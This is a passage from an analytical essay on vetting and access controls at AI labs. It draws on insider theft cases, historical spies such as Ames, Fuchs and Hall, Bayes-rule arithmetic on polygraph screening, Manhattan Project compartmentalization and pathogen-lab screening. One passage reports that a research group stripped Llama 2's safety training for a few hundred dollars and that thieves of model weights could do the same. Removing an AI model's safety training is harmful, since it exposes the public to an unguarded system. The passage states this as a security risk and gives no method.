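The evidence reasonably supports the claim that insiders are a serious route for stealing secrets. These are only the cases that companies noticed and that reached a court, and two of the three men could open the relevant files as part of their jobs. But the cases suggest that the typical insider is not an agent whom a foreign service placed in the company. Ding seems to have been an entrepreneur with stolen documents, and Li was changing jobs. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, argues that the most harmful insiders are those whom a capable outside organization recruits and directs. That seems plausible, but such people should be the hardest to catch, so the public cases are little help in estimating how many there are.

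The harm is harder to judge. Nobody has alleged that any of the three took model weights. Ding's theft may have saved his startup some engineering work, but his boasts to investors are poor evidence that he could have built what he promised. The recordings at OpenAI could help a rival or a negotiating partner a lot without making anyone less safe.

The argument is stronger for weights, though it rests on reasoning about what a thief could do. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish pointed out that a thief can remove a model's safety training. His group had removed it from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, for a few hundred dollars. Ladish also argued that anyone willing to steal a powerful model is probably in a hurry and unlikely to take the precautions its developer planned. He guessed that states had already stolen weights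 by then, though from models too weak for the theft to matter much, and models have become considerably stronger since.

Algorithmic secrets fall somewhere in between, since a thief still needs engineers and computing power to use them. The second premise is therefore convincing for a small part of what labs keep secret, and how much it supports vetting everyone depends on how many employees have access to that part.

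### Open code and false names

Many OpenAI employees seem to have had access to quite a lot of internal information, given the shared code repository that former staff and others described to Reuters. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. According to the same story on AsiaOne, staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

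OpenAI replied that it has separate, restricted repositories and that its recent actions show its security program "identifying risks and responding decisively". One source gave that claim some support, saying that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The former staff may well have grievances, and their account describes the past as much as the present. But their complaint is specific, and OpenAI disputed how much the shared repository holds rather than who can read it.

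If thousands of people can read a secret, one bad hire is enough to expose it, so vetting each of them matters more. But letting fewer people read it would probably take less work. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers who discussed the recorder case with them called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

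Screening is much better suited to catching applicants with false identities, the threat in Anthropic's filing that Constantin reported, because the deception already exists at hiring and the employer can check whether applicants are who they claim to be. Ordinary checks can still fail. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software worker who used a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. Meeting him in person would have made the deception far more difficult.

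### Spies who had passed the checks

Government clearances are the most demanding screening in wide use, so the conduct of people who passed them is a fair test of what screening can do.

Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for about two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He was short of money during a divorce. He betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were later executed. He passed routine CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a government salary of less than $70,000. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

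Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, approached Soviet military intelligence three years later, and spied on and off until 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test in those 25 years, and it identified him by buying a file from a Russian source rather than through vetting.

Edward Snowden first got his clearance in 2006 for a job at the CIA. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge collection of files on surveillance by the National Security Agency, the kind of leak the clearance process existed to prevent. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken his last contracting job to collect evidence. So he intended to leak when he changed jobs in 2013, but there is no sign that he intended to when he was first cleared.

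Jack Teixeira's case differs from the others because investigators had found a warning sign. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group. In high school he had been suspended over remarks about weapons and violent threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of it. The Air Force knew about the episode and cleared him anyway. His superiors later saw him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but did not properly report him to security officials. A stricter adjudicator might have kept him out, but would also have kept out many other people who said alarming things at sixteen or seventeen and never leaked anything.

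The same thing has happened outside the intelligence agencies. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, were both authorized to work where they did.

Four famous cases prove little by themselves, since people write books about the spies that screening missed. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, has tried to be more systematic by collecting every known case of espionage by Americans. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people. Its most relevant finding is that the great majority of spies with clearances had no intention of spying when they first got their clearances. They began spying years later because of money, resentment, a foreign attachment or a crisis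 at home, usually more than one of these at once.

There are only a handful of known exceptions. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuban intelligence when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, but screening did not detect it. She passed a polygraph test in 1994 and worked at the agency until 2001.

Even a perfect test of applicants' intentions at the interview would therefore have found nothing wrong with most of those who later became spies. This is a problem for proposals to vet lab employees only when they are hired, as Ding's case also suggests.

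But the PERSEREC numbers may understate how well screening works, because they leave out agents whom investigators turned away before they could get any secrets. If screening stopped every planted agent, the remaining spies would all be people who decided to spy after they were hired, which is roughly what the studies find. The studies would also find this if few foreign services planted agents, or if planted agents were rarely caught. The data can't separate these explanations, but they do show that entry screening leaves a large problem unsolved.

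### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Even when there is something to detect, the rarity of offenders makes screening mathematically difficult. The best-known account of this problem is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The Department of Energy had begun polygraph tests for staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories after a spying scare, and the report examined whether the tests could work.

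The committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed the polygraph's accuracy was close to the better results in the research it had reviewed. That was generous, because most of those studies asked about one specific act, such as a mock theft, and general screening is harder. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it also flags 1,598 innocent people, so someone who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

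The examiners can set the test to flag fewer people. The committee's second setting flags only 39 innocent people, but it catches only 2 of the 10 spies.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of spies among everyone tested. Let *s* be the share of spies whom the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags, which is its false positive rate. Then:

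**P(spy, given a flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

The top of the fraction counts the spies the test flags, and the bottom counts everyone it flags. With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, the result is 0.0008 divided by about 0.1606, or 0.5%. The table changes one assumption at a time from that starting point, except in the last row, which uses the committee's stricter setting.

| Spies per 10,000 | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
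| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 16% (1,598 people) | 0.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% (1,600) | 0.05% |
| 100 | 80% | 16% (1,584) | 4.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 16% (1,598) | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% (100) | 7.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% (10) | 44% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.4% (39) | 4.9% |

Catching every spy would raise the chance that a flagged person is a spy only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Nearly all of the possible improvement comes from flagging fewer innocent people. A test that flagged only one in a thousand innocent people would be remarkably accurate for a predictor of human behavior, but more than half of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

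At a lab with 5,000 employees and the same share of spies, one in a thousand, the original test would flag 4 of the 5 spies and about 800 loyal employees. Nobody knows the true share at any lab, but it could easily be higher because the secrets are valuable and the companies have grown fast.

Screening for common misconduct is easier than screening for spies. Suppose one employee in ten would take confidential files to the next job, as xAI says Li did. If the same test worked as well for that, which nobody has shown, 36% of the people it flagged would be real offenders.

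This may not apply to vetting in general, for two reasons. First, a clearance investigation uses records and interviews rather than a polygraph, and nobody has measured its values of *s* and *f*, so the table only illustrates how such numbers interact. Second, agencies investigate people who fail a test further rather than automatically dismissing them, so vetting should be judged by the accuracy of the whole process.

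The second objection is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how much extra checks help. Suppose the 1,606 people whom the polygraph flags undergo a second, independent check that is exactly as accurate. It would leave about 6 spies and 256 innocent people under suspicion. A third would leave about 5 spies and 41 innocent people, so one in nine of those still under suspicion would be guilty, which is enough to justify a serious investigation. But the checks would have missed half of the spies by then, and real checks are rarely independent. A reserved person with family abroad may worry the polygraph examiner, the background investigator and the manager for the same innocent reason.

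The committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. It also worried that agencies with too much confidence in the test might watch less closely those who pass it, as Ames did twice.

### Deterrence, easy cases and pressure points

Defenders of vetting reply that the arithmetic includes only the spies whom a test flags. They argue that vetting could also discourage people from applying or from betraying the employer later. It removes people who are easily identified as risks, they say, and the employer learns how others might be vulnerable to pressure.

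The evidence that polygraph tests deter espionage is suggestive but thin. The National Research Council's committee accepted that the tests may deter people and bring out admissions even if the machine is unreliable, because these effects depend on what the person believes about it. This has some support from psychology experiments, in which people who thought a device could detect their lies tended to admit more. Nobody has measured how much espionage the tests prevent, and doing so would be hard because people who were deterred don't show up in any count of cases.

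Past spy cases offer a little evidence on whether screening deters spying. John Walker, who sold the US Navy's codes to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, forged a record of his own reinvestigation to avoid a real one. He clearly feared the check, but it did not stop him. Hanssen told the commission that reviewed his case that he would not have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great. That supports deterrence, but he was describing the risk of being caught while spying, which monitoring and financial checks on current staff could create and an interview at hiring could not.

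The evidence is better for the easy cases. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA in 2007 at their urging. He lied about his contacts during the application process. The CIA did not hire him, and he pleaded guilty in 2010. How he was first detected is not public, so screening may not be the only reason he was caught. But it led him to make false statements that prosecutors could use, and he never gained access to any secrets. The false identities in Anthropic's filing are also easy cases.

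Vetting can reveal ways an employee might be pressured, such as large debts or relatives under a hostile government. She has done nothing wrong and may never do so, but the information lets her employer help with the debt or agree with her on what to do if someone threatens her family. Many of the spies in PERSEREC's studies had visible trouble with money, alcohol or work before they began spying, so earlier help might have prevented some of the cases. Many more people have the same troubles and stay loyal, and they will keep quiet about them if they expect to be fired for speaking up.

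Collecting such information also creates a risk. Ladish recounted that Chinese hackers stole about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including clearance forms that listed people's debts and foreign contacts. If a lab kept similar files on its researchers, a thief could use them to decide whom to approach and how.

Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence, and they call it an immature discipline compared with cybersecurity. Martin has written a textbook on the subject, so the criticism comes from within the field. The practices may still be useful, but a lab that copies them can't assume it knows how much safety they add.

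### What vetting adds to access controls

Access controls work without anyone having to guess who is disloyal. Teixeira did computer support and had no need to read most of what he posted. A system that showed him only what his job required would have protected those documents even if the Air Force had misjudged his character.

Technical controls can't fully protect a secret from someone who needs it to do their job. A researcher who designs a training method will still know it when she leaves, and no software can stop her from describing it to others. System administrators can often switch off the controls that restrict everyone else, which is how Snowden obtained so much material. For these people, the lab has to rely on judging their trustworthiness and on whatever monitoring it can do, so even weak evidence about trustworthiness is useful.

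False alarms are also easier to handle when fewer people have access. If a lab narrows access until 50 people can reach its most dangerous secrets, a screen as crude as the committee's polygraph would wrongly flag about eight of them. Each flag would still most likely be false, but an investigator can interview eight people and check their explanations properly, which nobody can do with 1,600.

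## Loyalty checks and compartments in the Manhattan Project

People who want to lock down AI research, including Aschenbrenner, often cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its managers vetted tens of thousands of people and limited what each could learn, but Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb.

### Whom the army looked for

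Security was poor at first. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, recalled that he had inherited "great carelessness" (*General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, recorded in 1965). One of the civilian leaders had borrowed a counterintelligence officer, John Lansdale, and sent him to the University of California's laboratory in Berkeley. Lansdale spent time there without saying who he was, and the scientists told him a great deal. Groves later built his own security force of nearly 200 men under Lansdale. Most of the officers were young lawyers, and many of the others had been policemen or insurance adjusters.

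According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, employees went through a routine clearance. Investigators looked further if this check raised a doubt or turned up too little information, as it often did for scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. They were mainly checking loyalty, which in practice meant looking for ties to organizations they considered subversive, especially the Communist Party.

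People with the right training were scarce, so when a check produced an unfavorable finding, project leaders weighed the risk against what the person could contribute. Groves later wrote that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed was "paramount". An adjudicator today must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, though Groves would probably have considered finishing the bomb part of national security.

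The project's security force found more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the declassified official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

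Some of the suspected espionage was real. In early 1943, investigators learned that communist employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information through party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent got technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory, which worked on reactors, before the FBI learned of him in April 1944. One of the employees the laboratory then dismissed was an army reserve officer who had taken highly classified material to a post in northern Canada. Security officials found it in his baggage and transferred him to the Pacific.

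Investigators seem to have caught these people mostly by watching Soviet officials and party organizers. The clearance checks had let them in.

### Need to know, with an exception at Los Alamos

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know everything their job required and nothing else. The National Counterintelligence Center gives examples of how far he took it. Managers divided up the blueprints for the production plants so that no one could work out the plants' purpose. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials over many suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, got a plausible but false explanation of what they were producing.

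The army also kept the project secret from most of Congress. It paid for the work from its general engineering budget until the cost grew too large to hide. In 1944 the War Department briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the funding approved without telling most other members. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, had heard rumors of waste and threatened to hold up the next year's funds. He got a guided tour of Oak Ridge in May 1945, after the army had spent most of the money.

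Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had different rules. Groves wanted the scientists there in uniform, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, at first agreed. But most of the people he hoped to recruit were working for universities and did not want to join the army, according to *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost*. The scientists came as civilians and lived behind a fence on an isolated site, where the army censored their mail.

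Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work with one another. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific colloquia, which he considered essential for solving hard problems. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes one of Oppenheimer's memos as an attempt at a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's compartments. As the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr explains in *Oscar Seborer* (2020), the compromise gave members of the scientific staff broad access, while technicians and other employees could see only what their tasks required.

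Exchange of information with other sites remained tightly restricted. In June 1943, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could share and named the people who could share it. They excluded production reactors, weapons and schedules from the exchange. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

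### How the spies got in, and what they gave away

Klaus Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about him, but Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who wanted him for the British bomb project, vouched for him, and he got his clearance (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*). The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his first offer to the Soviets to 1942, so he was already a spy when Britain sent him to America in 1943. An MI5 officer had thought he would be "rather safer" there because he would find it hard to meet communists.

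Groves accepted a British assurance that everyone in the mission had a clearance, and his staff never asked for an American investigation of any of them. No one on the American side looked into Fuchs's past, which was exactly the kind the project screened for.

David Greenglass did go through the American checks. He was an army machinist who had belonged to the Young Communist League, and whoever cleared him either missed this or let it pass. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him after he arrived at Los Alamos.

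Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard as the laboratory's youngest scientist, and he was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union, according to Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy. By then he had been working at the laboratory for months. Like most of the spies in PERSEREC's studies, he would have had no plan to spy when he was hired, and so nothing to confess to an interviewer.

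Fuchs did the most damage. He gave the Soviets "really detailed information on the design of the bombs", according to the historian David Holloway, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. He had also developed the theory of the control system for Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, so he understood both uranium production and weapon design. Hall reported on the main bomb designs and on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, according to the reference article *Atomic spies*. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges around the plutonium and how the laboratory cast them. Historians identified a fourth spy, the technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. He would have known about the circuit that fired the detonators.

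Carr rates the information available to Greenglass and Seborer as useful but narrow. This is some evidence that compartments worked, since each man could steal mainly from his own part of the project. Oppenheimer's compromise made Fuchs more dangerous because it let him attend meetings across divisions and learn something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. But stricter compartments would not have kept implosion from him, because he worked on it and was one of very few people who thoroughly understood it.

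The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Estimates of the time it saved through spying usually run from one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together, and MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history, gives one to two as the historians' figure. A stolen design could spare physicists some mistakes, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors, and the more that work set the pace, the less time the spies saved. Soviet physicists did value the help. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

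American counterintelligence learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Kassimeris and Price report that MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947, when he was working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, but found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections, while Fuchs kept his job. Decoded Soviet messages finally led to him, as the British government's historians explain in *What's the Context?* (2020). His conviction, however, rested entirely on his confession, according to The National Archives.

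### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Many of the scientists hated the compartments. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month. He wrote that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, another physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the army had needed to be strict, but said the "stiff price" was wasted talent and lost time.

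Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that a bomb was possible, made the most specific charge against the compartments. He told a congressional committee after the war that they had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium 235 for a bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier", he said, because the facts that belonged together "were in a different compartment". Szilard did support some secrecy. In 1939 he had wanted physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, which Enrico Fermi opposed.

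The delay Szilard describes came mostly before Groves, since the leaders of the American program had accepted by the end of 1941 that a uranium 235 bomb was feasible, several months before the army took over. Compartments could still have caused it, because the civilian committees had required them since June 1940. In one well-known case from 1941, British scientists sent Washington reports concluding that a uranium bomb would work, and Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, put them in his safe without showing them to its members. That probably delayed the program by months, though Briggs's own caution seems as much to blame as any rule. Szilard's figure of eighteen months can't be tested, because it is his guess about what would have happened without compartments.

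Groves had a good answer to his critics for the last part of the war. He said in the Nuclear Museum interview that the date of the first bombs depended only on when the plants delivered the uranium and plutonium. If so, freer discussion at Los Alamos in 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner. The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, partly sided with Groves, stressing that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. But the plants depended on science too, and more exchange between sites might have got them running earlier.

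Groves went further and claimed that compartments had made the project more efficient because they made people "stick to their knitting". This is harder to check than Szilard's charge, since there was no similar project without compartments. The closest comparison is Los Alamos, where Groves let the colloquium continue. He must have thought its benefits were worth some risk, or at least that he could not keep the scientists without it.

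Compartmentalization also created a safety hazard. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a colleague visiting Oak Ridge found workers handling large amounts of enriched uranium in water. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction. The army had not told them because it believed they did not need to know about bombs. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger, and Feynman told the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the physics. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant. A need-to-know rule requires the people applying it to know in advance who needs what information, and here they did not understand the hazard well enough to recognize it.

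### Oppenheimer's clearance

Nearly all the known atomic spies had communist sympathies, and in that sense the army was right to look for communists. But many scientists of that generation had similar sympathies, and only a few of them spied. This is the base-rate problem again, and Oppenheimer is its most famous case.

Oppenheimer had given money to causes through the Communist Party until 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been members. When Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, he had only an interim clearance. In June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a possible successor, but recommended keeping him with a stern warning. He also wanted to give Oppenheimer two bodyguards who would secretly monitor him.

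Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". Groves admitted in 1947 that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

A month later, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for the Soviets at Berkeley, but he would not say who until Groves ordered him to. He named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of romance languages, who then lost his job at the university. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets.

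Groves seems to have been right to take a risk on Oppenheimer. The laboratory succeeded, and no good evidence has emerged that he was a spy, though historians still argue about how close he had been to the Communist Party.

By 1954 the government needed Oppenheimer less, and he had made enemies. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with it. In December 1953 the commission, now led by his opponent Lewis Strauss, suspended his clearance. The charges covered his old associations, the Chevalier affair and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, a day before his advisory contract and clearance would have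 expired anyway.

Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair. The FBI had tapped his phones and given Strauss accounts of his talks with his lawyers. The board read secret files that his lawyers could not see.

Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about Chevalier's approach, and a strict adjudicator could have refused him clearance for that alone. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as it stood in 1954. But the commission already had most of this in its files in 1947, when it reviewed his clearance and let him keep it. The main change since then was political, including his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners in the majority said they based their ruling on his character and associations and did not count his advice against him.

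In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, vacated the decision. Jennifer Granholm, then the energy secretary, cited bias, unfairness and "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022).

Anyone who decides on clearances has this kind of power over critics. The criteria are broad, and many people have something in their past that falls under them. An official can overlook it while a person is useful and bring it up when she becomes a nuisance, without inventing anything or mentioning her opinions. His motive is then very hard to prove, and under *Egan* the courts do not review whether a denial was justified. Open Casebook, a site for law teachers, describes recent executive actions that revoked clearances to punish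 lawyers, civil servants and appointees, but adds that some court decisions suggest limits on using clearance decisions to retaliate.

Discovering a real spy makes such abuse easier. Senator Joseph McCarthy gave his first major speech on communist infiltration a few days after Fuchs's arrest. In Britain, MI5 tapped the phones and opened the mail of several of Fuchs's colleagues, including Peierls. Kassimeris and Price show that some scientists lost their access to classified work because of tighter security.

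### Where AI labs differ

The comparison with AI labs rests on several similarities, and each holds only in part.

The Manhattan Project had many contractors but, in effect, one employer. Groves was responsible for the whole result, so he could overlook Oppenheimer's record, and the army could send a suspect to the Pacific. An AI lab can dismiss a researcher it distrusts, but she may then take what she knows to a competitor. A chief executive who ignores doubts about a brilliant researcher is weighing the company's gain against a risk that falls partly on everyone else. One advantage of competition is that a researcher whom one lab pushes out for dissent can find work at another, while Oppenheimer had nowhere else to advise on nuclear weapons. If the government required the same clearance at every lab, a researcher who lost it would have nowhere else to go either.

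The war made people much more willing to accept secrecy. According to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, security rested largely on patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men". Workers who did not know what they were making had to take the rules on faith, and for about three years most of them did. A peacetime lab asks for similar discretion, but it is a private company with many foreign employees, and its need for secrecy has no end in sight. Franck could accept the harm secrecy did because the country was at war, and that harm grows the longer secrecy lasts. The war also shows the risk of watching only declared enemies. Project leaders expected German spies and found none, but the Soviet Union, an ally, was spying on them. The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging a conference room comes from Saudi Arabia, an American partner.

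Physicists published on fission until 1940, when a committee persuaded most of them to hold back papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. But the Manhattan Project itself then discovered much of what a bomb-maker needed, from the behavior of plutonium to the physics of implosion. AI researchers and their rivals have learned much of the field from published papers and openly released models. Compartments at an AI lab would therefore protect a smaller share of the relevant knowledge, mainly the lab's recent unpublished methods, and they would restrict people who are used to talking about their work.

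The physical size of the bomb program also protected it. Groves recalled that the power station for the gaseous diffusion plant was the largest anyone had ever built at one time. Fuchs could describe such a plant but not hand it over, and the Soviet Union needed four more years after the war to produce a bomb. This is a fairly good parallel for algorithmic secrets, which a thief also has to turn into a working product, but a poor one for model weights. The history of the atomic spies therefore probably makes stealing weights look less harmful than it would be.

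Weights are easier to defend in one respect, though, because most AI researchers can use a model without being able to copy its weights, whereas Fuchs had to understand implosion to do his job.

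## Screening for reliability in pathogen laboratories

The Manhattan Project's investigators mainly checked loyalty, or whether a person would serve another country or cause. Reliability is whether the person is stable, careful and honest. Klaus Fuchs seemed perfectly reliable to his colleagues while he was spying for the Soviet Union. Even if a scientist is loyal to her country, she may drink at work, hide her mistakes or go through a mental crisis, and she can do great harm if she handles a deadly virus.

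Security clearances screen partly for both loyalty and reliability, since SEAD 4 has guidelines on foreign influence as well as on alcohol and psychological conditions. The US government went further for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. Its personnel reliability programs can include medical examinations, psychological evaluations, random drug tests, and a duty to report changes in one's own or a colleague's condition. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens began screening for both loyalty and reliability after 2001. These laboratories resemble AI labs more than the Manhattan Project did, because nearly all of their research is unclassified and many of their scientists work in universities, where people are used to sharing their work.

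### A list of people who may not have access

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. No law prohibited him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes how the case led Congress to create a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From 1997, laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving a select agent, but not to keep what they already had.

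In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the strain in the letters, but the government could not provide a complete one.

Congress passed two laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent. The term covers anyone who:

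- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance
- is in the United States unlawfully
- is a citizen of a country that the government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless she is a permanent resident
- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- has been the subject of a formal ruling of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution

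The second law, in 2002, extended registration to every laboratory that possesses a select agent. It also lets the government refuse people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Under the current U.S. Code, a laboratory may give access only to people with "a legitimate need to handle or use" the agent, and must send their names to the government.

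The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment. The applicant gives fingerprints and answers questions about her criminal record, drug use and mental health history. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture grants or refuses access. Approval lasts three years, down from five. The FBI gets an automatic notice if the police arrest an approved person, and by 2009 it had begun rechecking names about every six months.

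This check is much narrower than a clearance investigation, with no interviews of neighbors and no judgment of the whole person. Dr. Lin, the fictional applicant for a Top Secret clearance, could have parents in Nanjing and shares in a Chinese company without falling under any of the categories, though her recent cannabis use might be a problem. She would not need to be a US citizen.

The screening rejects few applicants. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports early totals of 192 refusals out of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won, so even a check against fairly definite categories made mistakes. According to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, 8,902 people had approval at the end of that year. The program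 granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals during the year and refused 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health category. None was refused for ties to terrorism or a foreign power. All four appeals failed. From 2015 to 2023, the program refused between 10 and 30 people a year.

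The low numbers could mean that the check is too weak to find dangerous people, that laboratories screen them out before the application stage, or that some unsuitable people never apply. The National Research Council pointed out that nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing how many applicants are dangerous.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines for many years as a microbiologist at the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, when the Department of Justice was about to charge him with sending the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone.

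The FBI's case was circumstantial. The spores in the letters shared mutations with spores in a flask Ivins kept, labeled RMR-1029. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night around the time of both mailings and could not adequately explain why. Investigators also believed he had deliberately given them false samples. The vaccine program he considered essential was in trouble at the time, and an anthrax scare was likely to revive it. The evidence was never tested at trial, and nobody has produced forensic proof that he put the letters in the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey.

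A National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory evidence and reported in February 2011 that the science alone could not prove Ivins was the culprit (NPR, *Report army could have prevented anthrax attacks*, 2011). According to a passage from the committee's report quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), the flask was not the immediate source of the powder. If the spores came from it, someone must have grown more of them in at least one further step and then purified them. The powder in the New York letters also differed physically from that in the Washington letters. The FBI relied on other evidence too, so these findings do not clear Ivins, but they leave room for reasonable doubt.

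A second review, published the following month, examined Ivins's mental health. A federal judge had authorized a nine-member panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, to study his sealed psychiatric records. According to Lawfare, the panel concluded that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms and that those in charge did not look into conduct that should have worried them. In a passage quoted in Good Morning America's *Report 2001 anthrax attacks preventable*, the panel wrote that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who had pursued it.

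The panel's account is persuasive about the missed warnings, but less so about who sent the anthrax letters. The panel treated Ivins's psychiatric history as further circumstantial evidence that he was the killer. Saathoff had consulted for the FBI for years, and his panel already knew whom the FBI blamed. Knowing that makes old symptoms look more ominous than they would have at the time.

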